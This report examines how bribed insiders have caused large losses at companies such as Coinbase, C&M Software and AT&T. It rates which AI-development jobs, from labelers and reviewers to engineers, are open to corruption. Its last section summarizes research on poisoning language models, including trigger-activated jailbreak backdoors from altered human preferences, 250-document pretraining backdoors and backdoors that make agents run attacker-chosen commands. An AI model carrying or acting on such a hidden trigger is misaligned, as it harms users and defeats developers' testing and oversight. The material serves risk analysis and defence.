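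A small favor can lead to larger ones. Once someone accepts a few hundred dollars for harmless information, the briber has proof of a breach and can threaten to reveal it if the person refuses the next request. The person may also find the second breach easier to excuse than the first. It is unclear how often this happens. The tennis player Karim Hossam began by agreeing to lose one set and later recruited his brother, but money could explain that as well as fear could.

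### Low pay or unfair treatment?

People may steal from an employer or cheat because they need money, or because they think the employer has treated them badly. *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) partly separates these two motives. A manufacturer that had lost two large contracts cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. At one, the president spent about 90 minutes apologizing, showing the workers the company's finances and answering their questions. At the other, a vice president announced the cut in about 15 minutes with little explanation. A third plant had no pay cut.

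Greenberg measured theft as the share of tools, supplies and other stock that the company could not account for. During the cut it averaged 3.7% at the plant with normal pay, 5.7% at the plant with the full explanation and 8.9% at the plant with the brief one. The three plants had similar rates before and after the cut. The same pay cut therefore led to much more theft where managers had explained it badly. But theft also rose at the plant with the full explanation, even though workers there did not rate their pay as less fair than before, so the loss of money may have mattered too. Each treatment was used at only one plant, so some other difference between the plants could have contributed.

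CBIA's *Employees Might Cheat More for Less* describes an experiment in which participants reported their own scores and received either 5 or 25 cents for each correct answer. When everyone knew both rates, the people on 5 cents cheated more often, although each false answer earned them only a fifth as much. If people weighed only gains and risks, the lower-paid group would be expected to cheat less. *Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey of workers at 18 fast food restaurants, found that theft was related to whether workers thought workplace procedures were fair, but not to whether they thought their pay was fair.

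Pay relative to other employers may still matter. Chen and Sandino (2012), in *Can Wages Buy Honesty?*, found less employee theft at convenience stores that paid more than their competitors. Workers there had more to lose by being fired, as in Becker and Stigler's model, but they may also have felt more fairly treated. *Money matters* describes the link between low pay and corruption among public officials in earlier research as surprisingly weak.

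These studies suggest that resentment can matter at least as much as wages. However, they mostly concern theft and cheating that people began on their own. Accepting a bribe also requires trusting a stranger to pay and keep quiet, and resentment may not make a worker more willing to do that.

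## Where have bribed junior staff caused large losses outside sport?

Outside sport, the best-documented cases come from companies that gave junior staff access to customer accounts or payment systems. In most of these cases an outsider offered money, which makes them more comparable to match-fixing than studies of employee theft are. However, there are few figures for the workers' pay, and some of the best-known offenders were skilled specialists.

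### Customer records at Coinbase

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, hired the outsourcing company TaskUs, whose agents in Indore, India, answered customers' questions. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) cites an unnamed source who put the agents' pay at $500 to $700 a month. The agents could see customers' names, addresses, identity documents and balances, but they could not move anyone's money. Hackers bribed some agents for this information, and the breach affected more than 69,000 customers. Criminals then posed as Coinbase staff and persuaded customers to hand over their cryptocurrency.

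In a lawsuit against TaskUs, customers allege that the hackers paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account and that one agent took as many as 200 photographs in a day (Weiss, 2025, *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*). At that rate, four photographs would have earned her more than a month's wages. If she stood to lose two years' pay and had a 5% chance of being punished, her expected loss of earnings was only $600 to $840.

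CryptoNewz's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named, Filing Alleges TaskUs Employees Earned $500K* reports a lawsuit's estimate that the bribes totaled at least $500,000. The true figure may be much higher. One TaskUs agent's phone allegedly held data on more than 10,000 Coinbase customers, which would have cost $2 million at $200 per photograph and one customer per photograph. TaskUs denies the lawsuit's allegations. It dismissed 226 people in Indore but says it found only two who stole data.

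Coinbase (2025) said in a filing to American regulators that its monitoring had caught support staff opening records without a business reason, and that it had dismissed them. It concluded that these incidents were part of a single campaign only after receiving an extortion email on May 11, 2025. According to the lawsuit, the thefts had begun in September 2024. Coinbase refused to pay the $20 million the hackers demanded and offered the same sum as a reward for information. Coinbase's *Q2 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) records $307 million in expenses from the theft, including payments to customers and legal costs.

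An insider at CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, also shared pictures of his screen. In November 2025 hackers posted images of the company's internal dashboards as proof of a break-in. CrowdStrike replied that it had dismissed the man a month earlier and that nobody had breached its systems (Paganini, 2025, *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers*). According to Expert Insights' *CrowdStrike Fires Insider After Screenshots Sold To Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters*, the hackers said they had paid him $25,000 for material that included login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. Hackread's *CrowdStrike Fires Worker Over Insider Leak to Scattered Lapsus Hunters* describes the $25,000 only as an offer for access to the network. CrowdStrike did not say whether he was an employee or a contractor, so the case reveals little about junior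 staff. It does suggest that a company can limit the damage by finding the insider early.

### A login at C&M Software

C&M Software connects Brazilian financial institutions to the central bank's payment systems. João Nazareno Roque, 48, was an IT operator there who had recently moved into a junior development role, according to CyberInsider. TechNadu's *Tragic Fall* describes him as a former electrician whom hackers approached at a bar. The Record's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft* reports that Roque told police he had sold them his login. He received R$5,000 (about $900) for the login and another R$10,000 for entering commands on the hackers' behalf. Motorcycle couriers delivered the cash.

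The thieves then moved the money in a single night. BMP, one of the institutions they robbed, told police it had lost R$541 million (about $100 million). LACNIC (2025), the internet address registry for Latin America, cites a preliminary central bank figure of R$800 million in total losses across eight institutions, but also mentions reports ranging from R$400 million to R$3 billion. BMP quickly recovered R$160 million, and Bitdefender reports that investigators froze about half of the stolen funds.

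Counting only BMP's initial loss, the thieves took about R$36,000 for every R$1 they paid Roque. He either did not know what his access was worth or could not bargain for more. C&M blamed social engineering (tricking or manipulating people) and said its systems were not at fault. But if one junior operator's login and a few commands were enough, the company had given him far too much power. Police arrested Roque within days, but the money had already been stolen.

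### Many small favors

The bribery at the American phone company AT&T went on for years, unlike the one-night theft in Brazil. AT&T locked the phones it sold so that they worked only on its network, which made it harder for customers to leave before they had paid off their phones. In 2012 Muhammad Fahd, who ran a business unlocking phones, began approaching workers at an AT&T call center in Bothell, Washington, through Facebook. He paid them more than $1 million, according to The Record's *Man who bribed AT&T employees to install malware on the company's network*. The Daily Herald's *Bothell workers helped Pakistani in $200 million phone fraud* describes how he recruited one employee and then bribed that person's coworkers, much as Grigor Sargsyan's tennis ring grew through friends.

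The bribed AT&T workers at first unlocked phones with their own logins. Later they installed software that let Fahd's group unlock phones from outside the company. AT&T said in a 2015 lawsuit that a surge in unlocking requests had alerted it to the scheme. The Justice Department's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme* puts the total at nearly two million phones and more than $200 million in losses. The bribes came to roughly 50 cents per phone and the losses to roughly $100. Each unlocking caused only a small loss, but none needed separate approval. Fahd received 12 years in prison.

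In 2020 federal prosecutors charged six consultants who worked for merchants on Amazon's website. The Columbian reports that they allegedly paid nearly $100,000 to at least ten Amazon employees, who restored suspended accounts and products, shared internal information and helped with attacks on competitors. The Justice Department estimated that the scheme had given the merchants more than $100 million in competitive benefits since 2017. This figure measures the merchants' gain rather than Amazon's loss, and much of the harm fell on rival sellers and customers. Fox Business' *Six charged with bribing Amazon employees to help third-party sellers* reports that Amazon had judged some of the products inferior or even dangerous.

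Two of the six consultants had worked for Amazon. Prosecutors said one had taken bribes as a seller-support associate in Hyderabad, India, before he left and began bribing former colleagues. In a similar case, the Justice Department says a bank employee in New York sold details of TD Bank customers in 2021, then bribed an employee of another institution the next year to falsify records. He received at least $155,000 and enabled about $3.4 million in fraud. People who have taken bribes know which colleagues have useful access and may be easy to persuade, so a company that catches one corrupt worker has reason to look at that person's friends, including any who have left.

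Other bank staff have accepted much smaller bribes. Compliance Alliance describes an employee who accepted just over $6,000 and helped criminals move about $5.5 million out of the United States through cash machines in Colombia.

### Technicians who controlled the result

Chris Harn and Eddie Tipton needed no bribe, because they could profit directly from betting systems they worked on. Harn, a 29-year-old programmer, was a senior technician at Autotote, which processed most American bets on horse races. He first used his access to find uncashed winning tickets and counterfeit them. According to ABC News' *Horse Race Scam Foiled By a Quirk of Fate*, he brought the idea to Glen DaSilva, a college friend who had lost several jobs and was using drugs. In this case the insider recruited an outsider who was short of money.

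Harn then found that he could alter some bets after most of the races were over. In October 2002 another college friend, Derrick Davis, bet on the Breeders' Cup pick six, which requires the winners of six races in a row. Harn changed the ticket to show the winners of the first four races and every horse in the last two. It was the only winning ticket and was worth $3.1 million.

Daily Racing Form reports that Harn's earlier frauds had gone unnoticed for nearly a year, but this ticket looked so odd that an investigation began the next day. It picked a single horse in each of four races and covered every horse in the other two, which few honest bettors would pay to do. Officials withheld the prize. *Bettor, tote worker linked* (Hegarty, 2002) describes how university records connected Davis to Harn, whom Autotote had just fired. Harn pleaded guilty within a month. Track staff had caught another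 Autotote employee trying to cash counterfeit tickets in 1999, so the company had some warning.

Tipton was security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which supplied random-number generators to American lotteries. He added code that made the winning numbers predictable on three days of the year. Schneier (2016) notes in *Hacking Lottery Machines* that the machine had already passed a security audit. It produced random numbers on other days, so an ordinary test would probably have found nothing wrong. Testers face the same problem with a backdoor in an AI model.

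In December 2010 Tipton himself bought a ticket for a $16.5 million jackpot in Iowa. The lottery never paid, because the people who tried to claim the prize would not say who had bought the ticket. Bitdefender reports that investigators released video of the purchase in October 2014, and a colleague recognized him within days. Fortune (2015) reported that prosecutors suspected him of tampering with draws in four states over six years, and that three states had paid about $8 million in jackpots linked to the case. Market Realist's *The Man Behind USA's Biggest Lottery Scam Who Successfully Rigged the Draw* (2023) reports that he rigged five draws and later confessed.

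Tipton's case counts against a simple explanation based on low pay. He was a senior employee trusted to protect the lottery from this kind of fraud. Few people could check his code, and a few lines of it could decide a jackpot. He therefore had two of the three parts of the profile, outsized influence and low visibility, but not low pay. The same is broadly true of Harn. Tipton went undetected for much longer, probably because his winning numbers looked like any others, while Harn's ticket stood out.

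### Offers that failed

In 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, traveled to Nevada to recruit an employee at Tesla's factory there. After dinner and drinks, he asked the employee to help install malicious software on the company's network, according to Fortune (2020). His group would then steal data and demand a ransom for it. Kriuchkov later offered the employee $1 million, payable after the software was in place.

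The employee told Tesla at once, without turning Kriuchkov down (Electrek, 2020). Tesla contacted the FBI, and the employee wore a hidden microphone to later meetings with Kriuchkov. Agents arrested Kriuchkov as he tried to leave the country, and he pleaded guilty.

A million dollars is many years' pay for most factory staff, so fear of losing his wages cannot by itself explain why the employee reported the offer. He may have been honest, afraid of prison or unwilling to trust Kriuchkov to pay. Several circumstances probably made reporting easier. The request was plainly a serious crime from the start, so he could not tell himself it was a harmless favor. He would have had to act before knowing whether he would be paid. As far as is known, none of his colleagues were involved, and Tesla took his report seriously.

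The agents in Indore were in a very different position, if the lawsuit is right. Each photograph was a small act with its own payment, and coworkers did some of the recruiting. Team leaders and operations managers allegedly took part too, so an honest agent who reported an offer to a supervisor might have been telling one of the conspirators.

Joe Tidy, a BBC cybersecurity reporter, described another failed approach in 2025. Criminals offered him a share of any ransom if he let them into the BBC's systems through his laptop. He was an unusually poor target because his job was to expose such people. He consulted an editor, kept the criminals talking and then wrote about the offer.

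### Comparing the cases

| Organization | Insider's job | Bribe | Access or power | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | Outsourced support agents | At least $500,000 (alleged) | Customer records | $307 million in expenses in one quarter |
| C&M Software | Junior IT worker | About $2,700 | Login to a payment network | At least $100 million stolen, partly recovered |
| AT&T | Call-center staff | More than $1 million | Unlocking phones | More than $200 million |
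| Amazon | Employees and contractors | About $100,000 (alleged) | Restoring banned sellers, internal information | Over $100 million in benefits to sellers (alleged); Amazon's loss unknown |
| TD Bank and another bank | Bank employee | At least $155,000 | Customer records | $3.4 million |
| CrowdStrike | Not disclosed | $25,000, according to the hackers | Pictures of internal screens | None reported |
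| Autotote | Senior technician | None | Altering bets | $3.1 million prize withheld; earlier frauds paid out |
| Multi-State Lottery Association | Security director | None | Code that picked winning numbers | About $8 million in linked jackpots; $16.5 million withheld |
| Tesla | Factory employee | $1 million, reported | Company network | None |

The loss was about 22 times the bribe at the banks, 200 times at AT&T and more than 36,000 times at C&M. This range suggests that the size of a bribe depends much more on what the insider will accept than on what the access is worth. The ratios are rough because, for example, Coinbase's expenses include legal costs and part of the money stolen in Brazil was recovered.

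As in tennis, nobody knows how many people were offered bribes and refused, so these few cases cannot show how often junior staff accept them. Even the number who accepted can be uncertain. Perhaps only two of the 226 people TaskUs dismissed had stolen data, but the lawsuit alleges that the company dismissed so many because it could not identify everyone involved.

The cases are also a skewed sample. Journalists and prosecutors focus most on large losses, and a small bribe to an obscure worker makes a better story than a large bribe to an executive. Most of these schemes came to light because of something conspicuous, such as an extortion email, missing money or a very strange betting ticket. Bribes that bought something less noticeable, such as a false test result, would be less likely to appear here.

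## Which jobs in AI development fit the profile?

AI developers and their vendors rely on people whose jobs resemble those of the support agents at Coinbase's contractor and the junior operator at C&M Software. For these AI jobs, the profile of low pay, low visibility and outsized influence should also include low job security, because someone who expects to lose the job next month risks little by breaking the rules. Influence here includes access to model weights and trade secrets, as well as a say in training and testing.

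Researchers and journalists have written far more about data labelers than about the technicians, help-desk staff, junior engineers and cleaners who work around AI systems. The evidence on labelers' pay is fairly good, but most of the other ratings below are based on judgment.

### Labelers' pay in the United States

The most detailed American figures come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. The union's members include staff and contractors of Google's parent company. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them at length.

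The median wage was $15 an hour and the median paid workweek was 29 hours, which works out to $22,620 a year. Of the respondents, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities (the published breakdown, 63% often and 26% sometimes, adds up to 89%). A quarter relied on public assistance, and 22% had at some point been homeless because they could not afford housing. Half had been with their current employer for a year or less.

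The annual figure is only a rough guide to these workers' total income. It covers one job, and 55% of respondents had at least one more. But two thirds spent three or more hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% received any pay for waiting, so their true hourly earnings were often lower than the stated wage.

The sample is also small and self-selected. The organizers tested the questions on union members, then circulated the survey on social media and through worker networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. Workers who feared breaking a confidentiality agreement may not have responded. Some respondents rate search results or write help pages, and many worked on Google projects, so the figures may not hold for labelers at other developers. The survey is good evidence that many American data workers earn little, but it can't show what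 share of them do.

### Lower pay abroad and higher pay for experts

Labelers in poorer countries have earned much less. Stanford Social Innovation Review cites a 2023 report by Time that Sama, an outsourcing company, paid workers in Kenya as little as $1.32 an hour after tax to review violent and abusive text for OpenAI, though pay may have changed since. Just Tech's *Data Work and Its Layers of Invisibility* puts pay for such work in Asia, Latin America and Africa at under $2 an hour. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that many freelancers in the Philippines on a platform owned by Scale AI, an American vendor, earned less than the local minimum wage. The closest comparison for India is the Coinbase support agents in Indore, whose reported pay works out to roughly $3 to $4 an hour for full-time work.

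Someone who earned $1.32 an hour full time would make about $2,750 a year. If they stood to lose two years' pay and had a 5% chance of being punished, their expected loss would be about $275, compared with $2,260 for the American labeler. The real difference may be smaller, because a labeling job that pays badly by American standards may be hard to replace in Nairobi.

Low pay is also found in rich countries. UCLA Anderson Review quotes a letter from American legislators that cites an estimated median of $1.77 an hour on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Workers there spend much of their time looking for work.

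At the high-paid end of the market, Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for specialists such as programmers, lawyers and investment bankers. For *You Could Be Next* (2026), Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data, including a playwright who made $10,000 a month. But qualifications do not guarantee high pay. A scientist with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she and other specialists now did the same tasks as everyone else. A journalist interviewed for Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* labeled material in Urdu and English to pay her bills, and was paid only for the tasks she managed to get.

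High hourly pay also deters less if the work may soon end. An expert who earns $150 an hour, full time, on a project with four weeks left stands to lose $24,000. At a 5% chance of punishment, the expected loss is $1,200, about half that of a $15-an-hour labeler with two years of secure work ahead. This calculation leaves out any professional license or reputation the expert may have to protect.

### How subcontracting hides people from each other

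Several companies can stand between a developer and the person who rates its model. Some of the people who rate AI answers for Google work for Digitive, a staffing firm that supplies them to GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Japan's Hitachi. GlobalLogic has the contract with Google. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, GlobalLogic uses at least seven such firms alongside its own employees. The survey's 160 respondents named 28 different vendors.

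With this arrangement, a developer may know little about the labelers, because another company chose and screened them. That company may also be the only one that knows why it dismissed someone. Dzieza found that workers commonly sign up with several vendors while they wait for tasks. Unless vendors share information, someone whom one vendor dismissed for dishonesty could resume work for the same developer through another.

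The labelers often know just as little about the developer. Vendors give projects codenames and refer to the customer only as "the client." Workers who discover the client's name aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues. Some are so afraid of breaking these rules that they make up codenames for the codenames when they talk online.

This secrecy offers some protection. A corrupter who wants to tamper with one company's model may struggle to find the people who work on it, and a labeler may not know which model they could damage. But the protection is unreliable, since many of the workers in the survey knew that their ratings went to Google. Secrecy also makes dishonesty easier to excuse, because a labeler who doesn't know what a task is for cannot easily see whom a false answer would hurt. One Mechanical Turk worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they had labeled satellite images and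 still wondered what the images were for.

Subcontracting also makes it harder to report an approach from a corrupter. A labeler may have no contact at the developer, and a supervisor at the vendor may know no more than the labeler does. The vendor Mercor moved thousands of people to a new project in November 2025, and workers told Dzieza that it had closed the support and help channels, turned off private messages and assigned no visible team leaders. Turning off private messages might slow recruitment through friends, which spread corruption in tennis, but an honest worker would have had no one to report an approach to.

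### What sudden cancellations do to loyalty

The people moved in November 2025 had been tagging videos for Meta in a project called Musen. The project employed about 5,000 labelers at its peak, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*, and one contractor said managers had repeatedly said that the client was happy and had extended the work to the end of the year. Ngo (2025) recounts in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* that Mercor told the labelers on November 11 that the project was over because its scope had changed. Mercor then offered them nearly identical work at $16 an hour instead of $21.

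Mercor's $5 reduction was a pay cut of 24%. In Greenberg's factories, theft rose most where managers barely explained a pay cut. Mercor justified the lower rate by citing steadier work and more hours, but workers complained of chaos and unanswered questions. If labelers react as the factory workers did, the way Mercor handled the cut could affect the risk of theft as much as the lost $5.

The losses were larger in Kenya, where Sama announced 1,108 layoffs on April 16 after failing to persuade Meta to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026) reports that the staff had six days' notice. In February, some of them had told Swedish newspapers that their job included watching footage from Meta's camera-equipped glasses of people using the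 toilet and having sex. The timing does not prove that Meta left because of the disclosures, but other labelers could reasonably conclude that they and their colleagues may lose their jobs if they speak up. Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) reports that Sama was liquidating its assets by November.

Even a vendor's more senior staff have little job security. Scale AI laid off dozens of people from the team that works with leading AI labs, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026). People in such jobs may leave knowing what several competing developers are trying to teach their models.

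Dzieza traces many of the interruptions to the way developers work. For example, a developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry and pays a vendor to recruit chemists. The chemists produce a batch of examples, then the project stops while the developer tests whether the data helped. The developer may then ask for something slightly different, switch vendors or decide it has enough. Vendors keep more people on call than they need because waiting workers cost them nothing.

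Arbitrary dismissals weaken deterrence even when nobody resents them, because the threat of losing a job deters misconduct only if honest workers can expect to keep theirs. In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, usually without pay, and only 14% thought the standards for staying in the job were completely clear. Some workers on the vendor Surge AI's platform learned that they had lost their work only when they logged in and found no tasks.

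No worker quoted by Dzieza or in the survey describes taking a bribe or deliberately spoiling data. Many took pride in the work, and some stayed because illness, disability or childcare kept them from other jobs. These last workers may be very short of money but also have more to lose than their wages suggest, because they could not easily find other suitable work.

### Who checks the labelers and testers?

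Vendors monitor labelers closely, but mostly for speed. Mercor requires software called Insightful, which records what workers do on their computers and prompts them if they stop typing. It tracks activity rather than the honesty of their answers, and workers can switch it off. One retail expert evaded both the monitoring and Mercor's ban on AI, with no corrupter involved. She switched off Insightful when Mercor cut her target time from eight hours a task to three and a half, then asked chatbots to help write her questions and make the result look human.

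Employers also check the quality of the work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe a rater at the vendor Telus whose employer scores him weekly on test tasks, and GlobalLogic raters who must reach 97% accuracy. Such checks should catch someone who is consistently careless, but a bribed labeler who gave false answers on only one subject might still score well.

A labeler caught giving a false rating could also plausibly blame poor working conditions. Only 13% of respondents said they were never given tasks they had not been trained for, and many had too little time to be accurate.

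Reviewers decide whether to accept other people's work, so each affects more data than an ordinary labeler. They may also have less supervision, because the vendor would need to pay a third person to check them. One former worker for Outlier, another labeling platform, was an expert in business but lost marks when a reviewer without that background rejected an answer. Managers discouraged appeals because appeals took too much work. A corrupt reviewer there could reject good answers or accept bad ones with little risk that anyone would check the decision.

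Some jobs combine labeling and reviewing. Horgan (2026), in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, reproduces a recruiting email from Mercor for "generalists" who write questions and ideal answers and grade a model's output. Other workers write rubrics, the checklists that define a good answer. Graders apply a rubric many times, so altering one line could have more effect than submitting many false ratings.

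Red-teamers range from specialists at outside research organizations to casual workers on the same platforms as labelers. One platform worker had two hours per task to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if it did not. A tester on those terms has a reason to exaggerate failures, and a corrupter who wanted one hidden would have to add at least the lost fee to the bribe. Testers on a fixed fee lack this incentive to report problems. When only one or two people test a model for a particular danger, others may not notice what they leave out.

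### Technicians, help-desk staff, engineers and cleaners

Data-center technicians matter because they install and repair the machines that run models, which gives them physical access to equipment that holds weights. They probably earn much more than labelers, and cameras and entry records make their movements fairly visible.

IT help-desk workers reset passwords, replace lost security keys and restore access to locked accounts. These jobs are usually among the lower-paid in IT, and companies often outsource them. A help-desk worker may not have permission to open a sensitive file but could let an outsider into the account of someone who has it. Each request normally leaves a record, but someone has to read the records to see what was done.

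Junior infrastructure engineers maintain the software and computing systems used for training. They are junior only within their company, and at a leading developer they likely earn several times the national average. Their jobs can give them both influence over training and access to code and weights, a combination that hardly any other low-ranking job offers. Colleagues usually review changes to important code, but these engineers may have emergency powers to bypass that review so they can keep systems running.

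Cleaners, guards and maintenance workers typically earn little, often work for contractors, and may be in a building when almost nobody else is. In a well-run office they cannot log in to anything, but they could still read a whiteboard, pick up an unlocked laptop or let someone through a door. The harm they could do therefore depends on how careless other staff are.

### The ratings

D marks a rating supported by published data, and J marks one based on judgment. A high visibility rating means that others see much of the work.

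| Job | Pay and security | Visibility | Influence over training or testing | Access to weights or secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General labelers | Low pay, insecure (D) | Medium (D) | Low for each person (J) | Low (J) |
| Expert labelers | Often high pay, insecure (D) | Medium (D) | Medium (J) | Low (J) |
| Reviewers at vendors | Fairly low pay, insecure (J) | Low (J) | High (J) | Low (J) |
| Red-teamers on platforms | Varied pay, insecure (J) | Low (J) | High where few people test (J) | Medium (J) |
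| Data-center technicians | Medium pay (J) | Medium (J) | Low (J) | High, physical (J) |
| IT help-desk staff | Fairly low pay (J) | Medium (J) | Low (J) | High, through others' accounts (J) |
| Junior infrastructure engineers | High pay (J) | Medium (J) | High (J) | High (J) |
| Cleaners and other facilities staff | Low pay (J) | Low (J) | None (J) | Low, physical (J) |

Reviewers at vendors and the worse-paid red-teamers on platforms have all three traits, making them the closest match to the tennis umpires. Little research exists on either group, so this conclusion depends heavily on judgment. A reviewer would no longer fit the profile if a colleague regularly rechecked their decisions.

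General labelers fit the profile only in their low pay, because vendors check much of their work and each labeler contributes a small part of the data, though how much a small part can matter depends on the training method. Junior infrastructure engineers and data-center technicians fit it only in their outsized influence. Cleaners have low pay and low visibility, while help-desk staff have fairly low pay and wide access.

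The number of these traits a job has is a better guide to whether its holder would accept a small bribe than to how much harm they could do. Someone who wants a copy of the weights has little use for a reviewer, even one who would take a small bribe, and may find it worthwhile to pay an engineer much more.

### How AI agents change the picture

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, could take over much of the labeling, coding and monitoring. Some labelers already see this happening. A linguist told Dzieza that he submitted three or four rubrics a week until models improved so much that he could barely find one question they got wrong. His project ended, and five months later he still had no work. A rater on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that some of the AI tasks they rated were about rating AI tasks.

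If 1,000 labelers each supply 100 ratings, each person contributes 0.1% of the total. If the developer replaces them with an automatic grader and adjusts it using examples from ten people, each of the ten contributes 10% of the human judgments.

Similar changes could affect technical jobs. An engineer who approves code written by dozens of agents may have more power than one who writes code alone, and less time to read what they approve. If software handles routine password resets, the remaining help-desk staff will deal mostly with exceptions, where a false story is hardest to check. Agents that monitor computer systems could replace junior security staff, but whoever decides which alerts the agents ignore would have unusual influence.

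AI agents could also make corruption easier to detect. Software can compare every rating with those of other people and models, or read every help-desk record, which would cost too much with human staff. This depends on whether developers use agents to check the remaining workers as well as to replace others. The jobs of cleaners and data-center technicians would change least, because someone still has to enter the building to do them.

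## How far can a few data labelers change a model?

Most labelers supply a tiny share of what a model learns from, but in experiments a few hundred dishonest ratings or written examples have changed how small models behave. A commercial model is probably harder to change, because its developer uses far more data, can have several people rate each item, and continues to train and test the model afterwards. These protections are weakest where one person alone writes an example or a grading rule.

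### How ratings become behavior

In a typical task, a labeler reads a question and two answers from the model, then chooses the better answer. The developer gathers thousands of these choices and uses them to train a reward model, the second model that predicts what people would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the usual method, the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that a person would choose answer A over answer B:

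P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

The predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is 50% if the scores are equal and 88% if A leads by two points. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labelers' choices as well as possible. A dishonest choice moves both scores in the wrong direction, along with the scores of similar answers.

Next, the main model answers many questions and the reward model scores the answers. A training program adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the model's earlier behavior. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that this stage can amplify a bias in the ratings, because it pushes the main model toward whatever the reward model scores highly.

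Some developers instead use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the main model on the labelers' choices without a separate reward model. This removes one step at which the effect of dishonest choices could be lost.

Written examples influence the model more directly, because supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate the labeler's own answer. A prompt may have only one answer, with no others to offset it.

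Whoever writes a rubric can affect every answer graded with it. Developers hire specialists because few other people know the subject, so a specialist may write a rubric alone and be the only person on the project who could spot a mistake in it. In the experiments described below, researchers tampered with ratings, written examples or web documents rather than rubrics, so the claim that rubrics are a danger is a judgment based on how developers use them.

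### Dishonest ratings

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a labeler who marked the more harmful answer as better whenever a question contained a secret cue. They used models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and about 42,500 real comparisons.

Altering 212 comparisons, 0.5% of the total, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the cue was present, the smaller reward model scored the safe answer higher only 42.5% of the time, down from 73.3%. Without the cue, it was as accurate as before, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have detected the change.

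The main model was much harder to corrupt. It gave harmful answers in response to the cue only when about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, were dishonest. When the dishonest ratings all concerned one harmful subject, 3% was enough, but the effect was mostly limited to that subject. Rando and Tramèr suggest that the method resists dishonest ratings for the same reason it copes with honest disagreement between labelers.

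One person could produce 2,100 ratings in about seven weeks, assuming ten ratings an hour and 29 paid hours a week, the median in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey. But the share of dishonest ratings seemed to matter more than the number, so a dataset ten times as large would need roughly ten times as many dishonest ratings for the same effect.

Later studies have not established a threshold. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train 22 models on data in which 3% of the preferred answers mentioned a chosen company, politician or political issue. When a cue appeared in the prompt, such mentions rose by an average of less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and about 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models were not reliably safer. However, the researchers had rewritten the preferred answers, which a labeler who only chooses between two answers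 could not do.

*SAFER* (2025) summarizes earlier studies in which altering 0.3% to 0.5% of the comparisons changed a model. Other results suggest that changing a model is harder. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers altered 10% of the comparisons to make models speak negatively about AI. The models learned to favor the altered answers, but this only partly carried over to the answers they wrote. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a mathematical proof that misleading a model may take a large number of dishonest comparisons.

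Ratings can also change what a model presents as fact. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested 7-billion-parameter models trained on 2,000 examples, 200 of them dishonest. In one version, the researchers inserted false statements directly, and the trained model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers, while its score on a general knowledge test barely moved. Users who could only write prompts and vote on the responses also planted invented facts, false financial news and insecure programming habits. Labelers often have at least that much control, but few would supply a tenth of a commercial model's ratings, except perhaps in a narrow specialty.

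### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a much-cited paper from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied documents of the kind that developers collect from the web, rather than labelers' work. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data taught models of every size to produce gibberish after a cue, but 100 documents were too few to create this backdoor.

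The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. The backdoor still worked about as well, so its success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a simple behavior, producing gibberish, and did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. Their result therefore does not show that 250 documents can plant any behavior in any model.

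Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behavior and included the later training. They poisoned the first stage of training for three models of up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned (about 500,000 documents), the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with one type of cue and 10.5% with another.

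With 2,500 documents and the less effective type of cue, the figure fell to 1.4%, though this result comes from a single training run. The backdoor therefore survived the clean post-training, but its effect was weak even with ten times as many documents as in the earlier study. Larger models were more vulnerable throughout, which is worrying because commercial models are much larger than those tested.

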